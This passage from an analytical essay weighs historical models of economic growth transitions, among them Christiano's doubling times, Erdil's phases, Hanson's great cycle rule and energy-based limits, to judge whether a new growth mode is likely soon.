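A longer list of past transitions makes the next one look closer but smaller. If cities or printing count as separate transitions, each transition accounts for less of the total acceleration. Philippon's changes in the yearly increment are an extreme case, frequent but small. A forecast can't consistently combine the frequent transitions of a long list with the hundredfold speed-ups of a short one.

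Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives the length of each doubling since AD 1, based on De Long's figures:

| Doubling ends in | Length |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 years |
| 1570 | 600 years |
| 1765 | 200 years |
| 1860 | 100 years |
| 1900 | 40 years |
| 1940 | 40 years |
| 1960 | 20 years |
| 1975 | 15 years |
| 1995 | 20 years |

As with the growth rates by period, no single step stands out. The doubling time never falls by more than a factor of three from one doubling to the next, and a factor of three is about the smallest speed-up Erdil expects from a transition.

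Erdil suggested testing the models on a question closer to the forecast: if output has just taken T years to double, how likely is it to grow more than eightfold in the next T years? In Christiano's list, output grew more than eightfold after the doublings that ended in 1000, 1570 and 1765. It grew almost exactly eightfold after the one that ended in 1860, and much less than eightfold after each later doubling that can be checked.

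All three successes depend on the same industrial acceleration, so they are not separate cases. The commenter who debated Erdil thought the data contained at most one example of such a jump, and that this example was based largely on guesses about early populations. Erdil counted two because he included the start of farming. He conceded that a continuous model might predict ordinary growth better than his phases, but still would not trust it on this question.

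### Whether unlike causes can share a law

Another reader objected to the word "phase" because it suggests that a simple law governs the sequence. The two economic transitions may be equally important without having the same kind of cause. The reader argued that fewer people would expect a third to follow on schedule if historians called them "epochs" instead.

Erdil agreed that his essay did not justify the word. He had used only one feature of the past, the number of doublings each phase lasted. He argued in his defence that every forecast needs some model, and that assuming the present growth rate will continue is also a model, one that fails badly over thousands of years.

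This reply is a good argument against certainty that growth will never jump again, but it gives less support to the rule's numerical forecasts. A rule that two unrelated events happen to fit can show that jumps are possible without making their timing predictable.

In Erdil's example from physics, aluminium vapour cooled from 3,000 kelvin to almost absolute zero condenses, then freezes and finally becomes a superconductor. Density matters most in the first two changes, while the third affects how well the metal conducts electricity. Someone who had seen only the first two would not have known what to measure for the third. Similarly, a future economic transition might change something that world product measures badly.

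### The great cycle rule

Hanson has looked for further patterns in the same few modes. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, he matches each mode with the cycle people discuss most when describing its history. The last column of the table follows from his figures.

| Mode | Doubling time | Main cycle | Cycle as a share of the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | Ice ages, 100,000 years | 40% |
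| Farming | 1,000 years | Rise and fall of empires, 200–300 years | 20–30% |
| Industry | 15 years | Business cycle, 5 years | 33% |

He concludes that a cycle lasts a quarter to a third of the doubling time, although his figure for foraging is outside that range. He adds that the typical group grew from thirty people among foragers to a thousand among farmers and a million under industry, each roughly the square of the one before.

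Hanson then extends all these patterns to the next mode. It would arrive within a century, after a transition of ten years or less, and double output about every month. Its main cycle would last a week, and its typical group would have a trillion members. That is more than a hundred times the number of people alive today, so most members could not be human. He calls these very rough guesses and says he has no idea why the cycle rule should hold.

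A reader suggested one mathematical reason. If a new mode sped up every process in the economy by the same factor, the ratio between its cycles and its growth would stay constant. But this reader saw no reason why a new mode should do that. The suggestion also cannot explain the foraging row, since foragers did not cause the ice ages. Another reader said the rule amounted to picking out coincidences, and Hanson answered that he was reporting all the big correlations he could see.

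That answer doesn't solve the problem, because Hanson chose which of history's many cycles and kinds of group counted as typical. With only three modes, someone who can choose the quantities will often find a pattern. The rule for the length of modes is less arbitrary because it uses output throughout, but it rests on even fewer completed cases.

### How many more modes could fit

Physical limits restrict any such sequence. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could still grow about a thousandfold. If output per unit of energy stayed the same, the economy could double only about ten more times.

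Erdil's exponential model gives a 48% chance of a transition within those ten doublings. On these assumptions, industrial growth is slightly more likely than not to reach the limit before a successor appears. More efficient use of energy would leave room for further growth and so raise the chance of a transition.

If the next mode began today and lasted the usual eight doublings, it would make the economy about 250 times larger, which is within the thousandfold limit. Two such modes would make it about 65,000 times larger, far beyond the limit. If the first mode starts later, the economy will already be closer to the limit when it begins.

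When a reader asked about the shift after the next one, Erdil thought it was practically impossible to say what it would be like, but expected it within a few decades of the next one. The limits do not rule out the next phase, but they support part of the objection to a law of phases, because no rule can predict a seventh phase if the economy has room for only one or two more.

### The weaker claim

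Christiano draws much less from the record. When asked what historical extrapolation implies about whether growth will take off soon, he answers "maybe, maybe not". He expects accelerations to come more or less at random, on a timescale that depends on the current growth rate, so each doubling of output has a significant chance of bringing one. He also thinks several decades of slower growth are a reason to give stagnation more weight now.

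In his view, each exception or special cause added to the history makes the next acceleration harder to predict but no less likely.

Davidson reaches a similar position from what he calls an ignorance perspective. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and nobody understands the causes well enough to rule out another acceleration. He considers 120 years of steady growth too short a period to settle whether one will come.

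The waiting-time formula supports him. World product doubled about five times between 1900 and 2019. Using only hunting and farming as a guide, the formula gives about a 58% chance of that much growth without a transition, so steady growth over the past century is roughly what one would expect even if another jump is coming.

Even "maybe, maybe not" is a change of view for people who assume that the future will resemble the recent past. It is why Christiano mostly dismisses the argument that this century cannot be unusually important because most centuries are not. He judges the likely timing mainly by what is happening in technology.
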